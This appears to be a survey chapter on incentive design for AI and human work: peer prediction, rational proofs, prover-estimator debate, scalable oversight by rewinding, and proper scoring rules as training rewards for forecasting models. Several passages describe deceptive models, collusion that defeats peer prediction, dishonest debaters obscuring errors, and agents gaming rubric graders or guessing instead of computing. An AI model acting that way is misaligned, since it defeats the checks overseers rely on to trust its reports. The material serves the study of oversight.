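Xu and colleagues mention one way to use the clue against careless graders, from earlier work by Kong and Schoenebeck. The buyer pays careful graders extra for predicting what the careless ones will say. Careful graders can do this because they see an essay's formatting as they read it, while a grader who has seen only the formatting can't predict a careful reader's verdict. The method works only if careful graders can see whatever the careless ones noticed.

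### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, extend peer prediction to long written answers. Several language models answer the same question. A separate model, the "expert", estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading another's. The model whose answer the expert read receives

score = ln(probability after reading) − ln(probability before reading)

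Each answer is scored on how well it predicts the others. If an answer raises the probability the expert gives to another model's answer from 20% to 30%, it earns ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41. The idea is that someone who has solved a hard problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while a wrong answer is little help in predicting a right one.

Qiu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs, scored with the help of an expert model that had only 135 million parameters and without an answer key. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy. It recovered less when a language model judged the answers directly, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters.

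The method was also better at detecting lies when the expert was much weaker than the models it scored. Direct judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't solve the problem itself and relies on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer hurts its prediction more and gets a lower score.

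A buyer with a stronger judge may do better to ask it directly. The table shows how closely each method's scores correlated with whether an answer was correct.

| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low. Averaging the results by subject raised the correlation for peer prediction to 0.50. The correlation was about 0.80 in mathematics, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method therefore looks least reliable on questions without a structured line of reasoning.

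The theory behind the method assumes a shared prior, meaning that all the models, including the experts, start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays more. If the models' starting beliefs differ, a model could profit from a lie tailored to a particular expert.

Qiu and colleagues prove that a large, varied pool makes such lies unprofitable, because a lie that suits one expert won't suit the rest. The models' prior beliefs must be independent draws from the same population, and differences between them must have a limit. To ensure that no model can gain more than ε by lying, with probability 1 − δ, it is enough for the number of answering models and the number of experts each to be at least

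(16K ÷ ε) × ln(K ÷ ε + number of possible answers ÷ δ)

K measures how much beliefs can vary, both between models and in response to another answer. With K = 2, four possible answers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the formula requires about 1,470 answering models and as many experts. The main training experiment had four answering models and one expert, so its success is evidence for the method but not for this guarantee.

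The theorems don't cover collusion, and a large pool doesn't solve it. In a test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half the models were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two of the four models were deceptive, but results were mixed with three. The method also worked when the models came from different families, so it doesn't depend only on honest models writing similarly.

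For a buyer who wants research, the larger gap is that the theory assumes each model gets its information without effort. In the experiments, the dishonest models were instructed or trained to mislead, and none was trying to save effort. Several honest models with the same superficial first impression could presumably predict one another very well.

Companies that train chatbots on human preferences face the same problem with people, who may pick one of two answers without reading either. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan propose a method for these pairwise choices, called Acyclic Peer Agreement, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*. They hope to prove that it rewards effort as well as honesty and that uninformed answering is not an equilibrium, so a buyer can't yet rely on these properties.

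### Scoring written answers against a reference

If the buyer has a trusted answer for the checked items, a language model can also score the reasoning a grader or forecaster has written. Asking the model only which text is better encourages writers to pad their text. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that fabricated comments can raise the expected score.

*Elicitation GPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) uses the language model for a narrower task. The model first reads trusted reviews of many similar items and lists the points they make, such as "the proof omits the base case". It then records whether a submitted review agrees with each point, disagrees with it or doesn't mention it. A V-shaped rule, centred on how often each point is true, turns these records into a score.

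Suppose 20% of proofs omit the base case. Lu and colleagues' version of the rule gives the following scores for this point.

| What the review says | Base case missing | Base case present |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | 1 | 0.375 |
| It is present | 0 | 0.625 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A reviewer who hasn't read the proof earns 0.5 on average whatever it writes, so inventing criticism earns it no more than staying silent. A reviewer earns the most by finding a rare fault. Honesty is still the best strategy if the language model sometimes misreads a review, as long as it mistakes agreement for disagreement, or the reverse, less than half the time.

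Wu and Hartline tested the method on peer reviews from university courses. Its scores matched students' overall grades better than instructors' scores of the reviews did. Lu and colleagues then adjusted the scoring of each point to match instructors' preferences more closely while keeping honesty the best strategy. Both versions assume that a reviewer either knows a point or knows nothing about it. That assumption fits noticing a missing base case better than it fits a forecaster's view that a bill has a 65% chance of passing.

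### Splitting a budget between comparison and checks

A sensible rule of thumb is to buy spot checks first, until they make the work worthwhile without any help from comparison. The buyer should then pay for second answers only if

spot check equivalence > cost of a second answer ÷ cost of a check

Suppose the buyer has 1,000 items and $3,000 to verify them. A check costs $20, and an answer from another grader costs $1. Checking 10% of the items, as in the earlier example, costs $2,000. The remaining $1,000 buys either a second answer on every item or checks on another 5% of them, so comparison is the better purchase only if those second answers are worth more than the extra checks.

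The buyer can use the checked items to see whether the graders are relying on the same clue. On items known to be sound, two independent graders with 90% accuracy should agree 82% of the time. Agreement close to 100% would mean they were making the same mistakes, and the buyer should spend the rest of the budget on checks.

Xu and colleagues suggest estimating the equivalence by replacing some of a grader's answers with random ones and measuring how far its score falls. For an AI grader, answers from a quick, low-compute run of the same model would be more realistic substitutes. If the score hardly falls, comparison gives the grader little reason to do more than the quick run.

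Even when comparison passes this test, the buyer should pay much less for agreement than for passing a check. In the earlier example, lowering the payment for agreement from $100 to $10 a point would reduce the share of items the buyer needs to check from 38% to 14%.

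## Paying for a computation that is too expensive to repeat

Spot checks require the buyer to find the correct answer for at least a few items, and some computations are too expensive to check even once. Suppose a buyer wants to know what fraction of a control system's settings would trigger its alarm. With 60 on-off switches there are about 10¹⁸ settings, far too many for the buyer to try. The answer follows logically from how the system works, so no future event will reveal it, and the buyer has to pay someone to work it out.

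### Scoring the answer with one random test

*Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) showed that the buyer can make the right answer the most profitable one without checking it. The seller of the computation, called the prover, reports the fraction of settings that trigger the alarm. The buyer then tries one setting at random and makes the $100 Brier payment, treating the reported fraction as a forecast of whether that setting triggers the alarm.

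The probability that a random setting triggers the alarm equals the true fraction, so the prover earns the most on average by reporting that fraction. If the truth is 0.3, an accurate report earns $79 on average, and a report of 0.25 earns 25 cents less. The buyer only has to try one setting and do a line of arithmetic.

In an ordinary interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover until it is convinced. A rational proof pays the prover instead of requiring it to convince the verifier, and for counting problems the prover sends only its answer. Azar and Micali use the problem of counting the inputs that satisfy a logical formula, and many other counting problems can be converted into that one.

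### The utility gap

If the true fraction is p, a report of r costs the prover $100 × (r − p)² on average. Suppose the system has n switches and exactly one of its 2ⁿ settings triggers the alarm. A prover that reports 0 is wrong by 2⁻ⁿ, so it loses only 4⁻ⁿ of the top payment.

| Switches | Settings | Loss from answering "none", on a $100 payment | Top payment at which that loss reaches $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
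| 5 | 32 | 9.8 cents | $1,024 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 0.01 cents | $1.05 million |
| 20 | about 1 million | less than a billionth of a dollar | $1.1 trillion |

A prover with any noticeable computing cost will answer "none" without checking, even though the buyer may care a great deal whether there is one dangerous setting or none.

The utility gap measures this weakness. It is the smallest amount a prover can expect to lose by giving a wrong answer instead of the right one, as a share of the top payment. In the alarm example it is 4⁻ⁿ. (*Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2018) uses the reciprocal, so a "gap of u" there means a loss of at least 1/u.) For a wrong answer to lose the prover more than it saves in work, the top payment must exceed the cost of the work divided by the gap.

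A prover can also do only part of the work. If the true fraction is 0.3, it could try 2,100 random settings and report the result, earning about one cent less on average than it would for the exact answer. As with the coin flips earlier, a small payment is enough to motivate a good estimate, but motivating an exact count would take an enormous one.

A prover might lie on one question to set up a larger payment on a follow-up question, so Azar and Micali shrink the later payments until they total less than the smallest possible loss from lying on the first question. With ten switches and $100 for the first answer, the second could pay no more than about a hundredth of a cent.

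### Payments that keep the gap large

The gap doesn't have to shrink exponentially. Suppose the buyer wants to know how many of 1,000 records meet some condition, and checks one record at random. A count that is off by one then costs the prover a millionth of the top payment. That is tiny, but it shrinks only with the square of the number of records.

For some questions the gap doesn't shrink. Suppose the buyer asks whether any delivery schedule meets a set of deadlines. Finding such a schedule may be very hard, but checking one is easy. The buyer could pay $100 for "yes" with a valid schedule, nothing for "yes" without one, and $50 for "no". A wrong answer then earns $50 less than the right one, however large the problem is. Chen and colleagues prove that a buyer with very little memory can keep the gap constant for any problem that can be solved by answering a fixed number of such questions.

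A large utility gap doesn't guarantee that the prover will search, however. The gap compares the payment for a right answer with the payment for a wrong one, but before searching, the prover doesn't know which answer is right. If only 5% of these problems have a solution, a prover that always says "no" misses $50 one time in 20, so the search is worth only $2.50 to it. Cutting the payment for "no" from $50 to $1 would raise that value to $4.95, close to the $5 ceiling for any rule with a $100 cap. The utility gap would fall from 50% to 1%, because a false "yes" would now lose only $1. A buyer worried about laziness should therefore choose the smaller gap.

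### Checking one prover against another

Sometimes the evidence for "yes" is too long for the buyer to read. In *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015) let the buyer question several provers separately. The provers want the largest total payment and can agree on a strategy beforehand, but they can't communicate once the questions begin.

For example, the buyer could ask one prover for a few connected lines of a long calculation and another for just one of those lines, and pay nothing if their versions of that line differ. The second prover doesn't know which other lines the buyer asked for, so the pair do best by answering from a single calculation fixed in advance. The buyer also checks that the lines follow from one another, so the provers don't profit from agreeing on a convenient falsehood, whereas forecasters could in peer prediction.

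This makes a constant gap possible for a much larger class of problems, including some whose proofs would be exponentially long. Two provers are enough, with one message giving the answer, one set of questions and one set of replies. However, the theory gives the provers unlimited computing power and leaves out their costs.

*Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) criticises earlier rational proofs for leaving out those costs and designs a scheme that includes them. Two provers run the same program. Each privately submits its answer, its running time and a short cryptographic fingerprint of every step of the calculation. If the submissions match, the buyer pays both provers a modest fee without checking anything. If they differ, the buyer acts as referee and pays a large reward to a prover that wins the dispute and nothing to one that loses.

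Refereeing takes little computation because the fingerprint is built as a tree, with each branch summarising part of the calculation. The buyer follows the disagreement down the tree to a piece small enough for the buyer to check. A calculation with a million steps and a thousand memory cells has a billion entries, but the tree is only about 30 levels deep.

Suppose the job costs each prover $10, matching submissions earn $15 each, and winning a dispute earns $100.

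| What the provers do | First prover's profit | Second prover's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both run the program | $5 | $5 |
| Both submit the same invented result | $15 | $15 |
| The first runs the program, the second invents a result | $90 | $0 |

Both provers would like to agree on an invented result, but each could then make $90 by secretly running the program. Kong and colleagues prove that honest computation is essentially the only equilibrium, even if the provers can talk to each other. The fingerprint also stops a lazy prover from guessing, because it could guess a "yes" or "no" answer correctly half the time but couldn't guess the fingerprint.

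The proof requires that the provers can't make binding agreements to share the money. An operator that secretly owned both could stage a dispute, run the program once and keep $90. The fingerprint also multiplies each prover's work by roughly the logarithm of the memory used, or about ten for a thousand cells. A buyer with many jobs can nearly halve the total bill by giving most of them to one prover and only a few to both.

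Kong and colleagues contrast this with TrueBit, a blockchain system in which anyone may challenge a posted answer and the solver loses a deposit if the challenge succeeds. In equilibrium, its participants sometimes skip the work and answer at random. If solvers were always honest, challengers would gain nothing from checking, and solvers could then cheat safely.

### Many quick guesses in place of one answer

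Even when the right answer pays best on every question, a prover may earn more by answering more questions badly. In the record-counting example, a prover that always reports one half earns exactly $75 per question without reading any records, while an honest prover earns at most $100. If counting 1,000 records takes as long as submitting 1,000 guesses, and the buyer has enough questions, the guesser earns $75,000 in the time the honest prover needs for one answer. Multiplying all the payments by ten doesn't help, because the guesser's income also rises tenfold.

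Guessing one half is the computational equivalent of copying the consensus, and the rule pays generously for it. The buyer could subtract the $75, as it would subtract a consensus score, so that guessing would earn nothing. But then a prover that did the count and found that exactly half the records qualified would also earn nothing, and one that reported any other fraction could owe money after an unlucky test.

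Campanelli and Gennaro ask for a stronger property called sequential composability (described in the history of the field in *Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs*, Musatov and Potapov, 2023). It requires that a prover with a fixed amount of computing time cannot earn more from many answers that take little computation than from one correct answer. This holds if a prover who does a tenth of the work on a question expects at most about a tenth of the full payment.

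A buyer who can afford to repeat one job in a hundred can collect 100 answers, rerun one job at random, and pay for the batch only if that answer is right. A prover that does 30% of the jobs and guesses the rest gets paid about 30% of the time, if the answers are hard to guess.

If even one rerun is too expensive, the buyer can check a single path through the calculation. The prover states the final result and the two values that produced it. The buyer checks that step, then picks one of the two values at random and asks how the prover got it. The buyer repeats this until the path reaches the original inputs. The prover receives the full payment if every step on the path is correct, and nothing otherwise.

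A false result must depend on at least one false value at every level, but the buyer might not choose the path that leads to the error. In a calculation ten levels deep, one path may have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie, so the buyer would need about 4,700 paths to catch 99% of lies. The method therefore suits shallow calculations. For the fast Fourier transform, a standard tool of signal processing, a fixed number of paths is enough at any size, but only if the prover has to reply at once. Otherwise, the prover could wait to see which path the buyer chose and compute only the values on it.

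### Computations that consult human judgment

A buyer of ordinary computation can also demand a cryptographic proof instead of relying on incentives. Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro (2024) describe more than a decade of progress on proofs that are much shorter than the calculation and quick to verify. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) study scalable oversight, which means supervising AI work that is too complex for people to check in full. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, they point out that off-the-shelf proofs can't handle a calculation that consults a person or an outside database. One of their examples is an AI system that reads hundreds of pages of company records and lists the laws the company has broken.

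One approach is debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person settles one narrow point at the end, much as Kong and colleagues' referee does. It can fail when a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard ones. Suppose a debater claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. Its opponent can quickly test the number and find that it isn't prime, but finding the range with the factor may be computationally infeasible, so the opponent can't say which claim is false.

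In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), the prover still breaks the question into smaller claims, but the opponent, now called the estimator, only has to give their probabilities. The prover then picks a claim and bets that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If each of the ten ranges is equally likely to contain the factor, the estimator gives each claim that a range doesn't contain it a 90% chance of being true, and adds that the claims can't all be true. A prover that doesn't know where the factor is can't expect to profit from betting against those probabilities.

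An honest prover must be able to answer every smaller claim that comes up. It must also find an argument that doesn't depend too delicately on any few of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this by a number ρ: if each smaller claim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of changing. When two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, for instance, the claim that most studies do so has ρ = 4. A correct argument that is too delicate loses the debate, because the method can't distinguish it from a false one. (An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined this condition incorrectly.)

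The person judges only one small claim in the last round. Most of the cost falls on the estimator, whose work in the proof is at most on the order of

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² ÷ η²

steps, each of which may call the prover's model. Here q is the number of claims at each level, d the number of levels, n the length of the question and η the extra reward that a dishonest prover might still get. The first two factors multiply to 128 with two claims per level and 16,384 with four.

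The utility gap causes trouble here too. An honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), while the reward in the last round can be as high as 1. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the guarantee is 1/4,096. The dishonest prover's η must be smaller still, which multiplies the estimator's work by more than 16 million. This is an upper limit from a proof, and a trained estimator might need much less work, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect a saving over writing out the whole argument only when ρ is far smaller than q.

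Guan and colleagues' method needs only one AI system, which may be dishonest. The checker saves a copy of the system's state, asks a question, restores the saved copy and asks another. The system doesn't remember the first question, so it can't adapt its second answer to it. The method uses no cryptography, which Guan and colleagues consider an advantage because AI is increasing scrutiny of the unproven assumptions behind cryptographic proofs.

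Checking a random sample of the human judgments works when the final answer would stay the same even if a small share of them, say 5%, were different. The prover supplies its prediction of every human judgment in the calculation and shows that these predictions lead to its answer. If the answer is wrong, more than 5% of the predictions must be wrong, so 90 random checks will find at least one error 99% of the time. The number of checks needed depends on the 5% threshold and hardly at all on the length of the calculation.

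In a small experiment, Guan and colleagues replaced the person with a simple program that recognises handwritten digits from six visible pixels. The largest calculation took a majority vote over 67 million of the program's outputs. The checker queried the program about 80 times and, excluding one-time preparation, took an eighth as long as running the whole calculation. The prover took about 60 times as long as running it. A buyer who also pays for the prover's computing therefore saves money only if the judgments are expensive, as human judgments are.

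Guan and colleagues don't discuss payment, but the buyer could pay $100 for an answer that passes the check. In the basic version, a correct answer always passes and a wrong one passes at most a third of the time, so a wrong answer earns at least about $67 less on average, however long the calculation is. A model that guesses quickly might still make enough money from the wrong answers that pass. The buyer can prevent this by making the check stricter, and in the experiment the chance of a wrong answer passing was below one in a trillion. This all depends on the buyer controlling the machine that runs the model, because an outside operator could keep a record of the earlier questions.

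## Using a forecasting score as a training reward

A developer can use a forecast's score as a training reward without paying anyone. Training on rewards is called reinforcement learning, and recent work on AI forecasters mostly does it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant.

### How a score becomes a training signal

The model makes several attempts at one question, typically 8 or 16, each with its own reasoning and final probability. Once the outcome is known, the developer scores every attempt and subtracts the group's average:

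advantage = score of the attempt − average score of the group

The algorithm then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely in future and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a question with a consensus of 0.7. It copies the consensus in two of them, and in the other two it researches the question, finds favourable evidence and reports 0.9. If the reward is the negative Brier score, the advantages are as follows.

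| Attempt | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Copies, reports 0.7 | −0.04 | +0.16 |
| Researches, reports 0.9 | +0.04 | −0.16 |

If 0.9 is the right probability, research has an average advantage of 0.9 × 0.04 − 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.02. But one time in ten, the algorithm reinforces copying. The developer needs more questions to reduce the effect of this luck, because more attempts at the same question all share the same outcome.

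If all four attempts report 0.7, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question, however useful the unread evidence was. If a model does research in only one attempt out of 50, 85% of groups of eight will contain no researched attempt. This kind of training can strengthen an existing habit of research more easily than it can start one. Subtracting the consensus's score, which saved the buyer a lot of money earlier, doesn't help because it shifts every attempt's score by the same amount and leaves the advantages unchanged.

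A model can learn to do more research by imitation. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on the research transcripts of a larger one. Its searches and other tool calls rose from 1.4 to 3.7 per forecast, and its Brier score on later events improved from 0.924 to 0.749. (This version of the score adds up the squared errors on every possible answer, so it runs from 0 to 2.) Giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.771, so the model went from much worse than that to slightly better.

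Another option is to reward the research itself. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) first trains the forecaster by imitation, then has a second model grade each segment of its research against a rubric. Attempts that all forecast a probability of 0.7 can therefore earn different rewards. However, the forecaster may learn to produce research that gets high grades without being good.

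### Why the developer shouldn't divide by the spread

The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the example above, that standard deviation is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't. Dividing by it turns every advantage into +1 or −1, so an overconfident attempt no longer loses more when it is wrong than it gains when it is right.

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out which probability the model then learns to report. For large groups, training acts as if each outcome's probability were divided by the spread of scores under that outcome. If the evidence supports an 80% chance of "yes", the calculation gives 0.8 ÷ 0.04 = 20 for "yes" and 0.2 ÷ 0.16 = 1.25 for "no", so training pushes the model towards reporting 20 ÷ 21.25, or 94%. In their experiments, dividing by the spread made forecasts steadily worse under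 both the Brier and logarithmic scores, while the model's top answer was right about as often as before.

The division also exaggerates trivial differences. A group split between 0.70 and 0.71 changes the model as much as one split between 0.7 and 0.9. Subtracting the average is harmless because it doesn't change the expected direction of training.

### A length penalty as a cost of effort

A developer who wants shorter answers might subtract a small penalty from the reward for every token. Suppose the penalty is 0.00003 per token, and research adds 0.04 to the expected score but takes 2,000 tokens. The total penalty for research is 0.06, so research lowers the expected reward by 0.02, and training teaches the model to copy the consensus instead.

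A token penalty that looks tiny can far exceed what the tokens actually cost. On the $100 Brier payment, a penalty of 0.00003 per token is equivalent to $3,000 per million tokens. If the operator pays $10 per million, the research costs it two cents and earns it $4. The penalty would have to be 300 times smaller to reflect that cost.

Even a penalty below the break-even point of 0.00002 per token slows learning. At 0.000015 per token, research still gets a higher reward than copying, but by only 0.01 per question. Outcomes vary by chance as much as before, so the expected gain takes about 1,090 independent questions to reach two standard errors, instead of about 70. With a few thousand training questions, a model may drift towards copying even though research gets a slightly higher reward.

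### Five proper rules and one model

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of rule matters in training. They trained the 120-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS-120B five times, using a different strictly proper rule as the reward each time. Each run used the same 7,076 questions about news events, with eight attempts per question and no division by the spread. They tested the resulting models on 965 other questions.

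They used the logarithmic, Brier and spherical rules, plus two from the "beta" family, which lets the designer choose where errors count most. Beta(2,8) emphasises errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) those near 50%. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Average tokens per answer |
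|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

All five rules improved the Brier score significantly. The best improvement, 0.021, is worth about $2.13 a question on the $100 payment. The differences between the rules are much less certain because the main comparison used one training run per rule. When Turtel and colleagues trained three models with each of the two leading rules, logarithmic and Brier, the logarithmic rule scored slightly better, at 0.1651 against 0.1662. That gap is smaller than the variation among the three Brier runs, which ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682.

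The Beta(8,8) model wrote more than seven times as many tokens as the spherical model and forecast worse, so length was a poor guide to quality. The token counts are also little evidence of which rule would encourage the most research, because the models couldn't search and worked from news summaries that the researchers supplied. Nor were the models penalized for using more tokens, unlike the forecaster in the theory of effort, who pays for coin flips. The lengths might well change in another training run, and the three-run comparison doesn't report them.

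Most of the improvement came from better use of numbers. Turtel and colleagues split the improvement into changes in bias (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), information (forecasts that vary with the outcomes) and noise (forecasts that vary for no good reason). Reduced bias accounted for the largest part under every rule. About 28% of the test events happened, and training lowered many forecasts.

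Over three runs, models trained with the Brier score consistently gained more information, while those trained with the logarithmic score had less noise and bias. No other difference between the rules persisted. A buyer who averages several forecasts might prefer the Brier models, since averaging removes some noise but can't add information.

### Training the search as well as the forecast

AlphaBet, the system trained by Ye, Zhang and colleagues, does its own research. It starts from GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, and can search a news archive, read articles and run calculations before giving its probabilities. The agent forecasts each training event as of several dates before it resolves, and can find only articles published by the forecast date. The reward is the Brier score against the outcome, with small penalties for badly formatted answers. The agent is limited to 200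 tool calls per forecast, but searching within that limit doesn't reduce its reward.

On 230 later events, training improved the multi-answer Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. To find out how much of this came from better research, the researchers saved the articles found by AlphaBet, the trained model, and by the untrained model, and gave them to four models that couldn't search. Two of the four, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had no part in the training. All four scored better with AlphaBet's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, AlphaBet scored about 0.06 better than the untrained model, and with no articles it scored 0.035 better.

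Rewarding outcomes therefore taught the agent to find more useful evidence, but better evidence accounts for only about a fifth of the improvement. Most of the improvement came from turning evidence into better probabilities, which a forecaster can learn without doing any more work.

Training a model on supplied articles may even make it do less research. The researchers retrained the same base model with OpenForecaster, an earlier method in which the articles are fixed. When given search tools, the retrained model made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model, and its Brier score on the 230 events was worse. OpenForecaster's reward formula also differed, so the fixed articles may not be the only cause.

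AlphaBet's questions come from Forecast-Dojo, a collection of 1,568 resolved Polymarket events and 18.8 million dated news articles. Ye, Wang and colleagues use the market prices to choose events and as a benchmark, but never show them to the agents. AlphaBet's prompts also omit prices and contain only the question, the possible answers, the resolution rules and the date. Neither system can learn to copy a price from its prompt, although an article might quote one.

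Hiding the market price from an agent doesn't make its forecasts more accurate than the price. Research tools improved the Brier scores of all 12 models tested on Forecast-Dojo, but the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.546, worse than the market's 0.498. AlphaBet typically gave the actual outcome about a third less probability than the market did. An agent trained without the price also gets no practice at deciding when to depart from it, which is what a buyer who already has the price needs.

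The Forecast-Dojo results are also evidence against rewarding searches directly. Models that recorded more new evidence in their notes improved more between their first and last forecasts of an event, with a correlation of 0.74 across the 12 models. The correlation between improvement and the number of searches was only 0.31.

### Outcomes or market prices as the target

Scoring forecasts against the market price instead of the outcome would remove the luck from each training example. The developer also wouldn't have to wait for events to resolve. If the price is 0.7, a report of 0.7 always gets the top score. But a model that finds good evidence for 0.9 and reports it scores 0.04 worse than one that copies the price.

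A developer could compromise by scoring forecasts against the average of the price and the outcome. The table shows what happens after favourable evidence in the running example.

| Training target | Best report | Expected gain over copying |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| Average of outcome and price | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Price | 0.7 | 0 |

The compromise halves the effect of luck, but it also cuts the gain from research to a quarter and trains the model to move its forecasts only half as far as its evidence justifies.

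The main case for prices comes from Levy (2025), *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis posted publicly in June 2026. Levy first simulated the problem with school mathematics questions whose answers lay between 25 and 75. A small model trained on the exact answers got about 75% right. Levy then treated each answer as a percentage chance and rewarded the model according to a random draw, so an answer of 60 became 100 with probability 60% and 0 otherwise. That model got about 65% right, slightly worse than a model rewarded only for the format of its answers.

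Levy then trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 512 busy Polymarket markets, with the current price as the target and a short news summary in the prompt. On average, each model's forecasts were closer to the market price than those of the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A program that copied the price would have had the best possible score, so the result doesn't show that the models predicted events better than Sonnet or added anything to the market.

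The prompt didn't normally include the market price, so the models had to infer it from the news. Levy found the exact price or something close to it in eight of 1,024 summaries, too few to explain the result. A model that can infer the price could be useful to a buyer who has no market to consult, but a buyer who has one would be paying for an imitation of a price they can already see.

Levy's attempt to train on outcomes failed, with the models answering 50% to every question. But those runs also used different questions and a Wikipedia search tool, so the training target wasn't the only change. In a note added in October 2026, Levy also regrets dividing by the spread in those runs and says this weakens their results. The successes of Turtel and colleagues and of AlphaBet show that outcomes aren't too noisy to train on, at least for models with over 100 billion parameters and thousands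 of training examples. For a small model with a few hundred questions, prices may still be the better target to start with, provided the developer switches to outcomes before expecting the model to beat the market.

### Promising the model a reward

Telling a model that it will be paid is cheaper than training it. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, tried this with an imaginary currency. Three models predicted whether six other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. In half the runs, they also bet up to 100,000 "LLMCoin" on each prediction and were told to finish with as much as possible.

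Accuracy was 79.1% without the bets and 81.5% with them. With nine runs in each condition, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). The betting runs improved more from the first round to the last, partly because they started lower, at 75.3% compared with 79.4%.

The size of the bets was more informative. Predictions backed by at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time (168 of 170), compared with 74% for those backed by 1,000 or fewer. Asking a model for a stake therefore seems a reasonable way to find out how confident it is, but these results don't show that the stake made the model work harder.

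Larger studies also suggest that promised rewards do little. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros, and found that offers of money had no detectable effect on accuracy. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), a small Mistral model wrote slightly less when offered money (an average of 440 tokens instead of 452) and slightly more when threatened with losing it (470).

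Offering models an outcome they prefer, instead of money, may not improve their work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) identified seven models' preferences by having them choose repeatedly between outcomes, such as different policies or saving lives in different countries. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund one of these outcomes if its essay, translation or other writing won a competition. Independent AI judges preferred the work done for a favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

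Telling the models how important it was to do well had a much larger effect, and the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time. But the judges also tended to favour longer pieces, and none of the tasks involved forecasting, so a buyer shouldn't assume that the same instruction would produce better research. It is still easy to try, and there is little reason to promise a model imaginary pay rather than tell it to search thoroughly.

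### Teaching an agent when to stop

An agent that always searches thoroughly will waste money on questions where the next search adds nothing. Subtracting the cost of information from the reward can train it to stop.

*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) gives examples of an agent inspecting less after training in one simulated game and more in another. In the first game, the agent pays to inspect options and then chooses one. Both the untrained and the trained agent found an option worth 93.29 early on. The untrained agent went on to inspect all 14 options at a cost of 134 and finished with −40.71. The trained agent stopped after eight inspections, which cost 27, and finished with 66.29. In the second game, the untrained agent bought stock before it had looked at all the products, while the trained agent examined all eight first.

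Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, study an agent that needs access to several tools, such as databases, each with its own cost. If the agent looks only one step ahead, it should add the next tool when

expected increase in the value of the result ÷ cost of the tool ≥ price of a unit of cost

For a forecaster on the $100 Brier payment, a search that will move the forecast five percentage points up or down is worth 25 cents, so the forecaster should run it only if it costs less than that.

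An agent that looks only one step ahead can stop researching too soon. In the earlier example with two coins, seeing either coin alone leaves the forecast at 50%, so the agent would never look at the first. Feng and colleagues therefore train their stopping rule on past tasks by comparing the payoff from stopping now with the best payoff from continuing any number of steps. The training gives more weight to mistakes that would have reduced the payoff more. In a test on retail customer service, their rule reduced the number of information-gathering tools given to the agent from 7 to 4.4, with about the same success rate.

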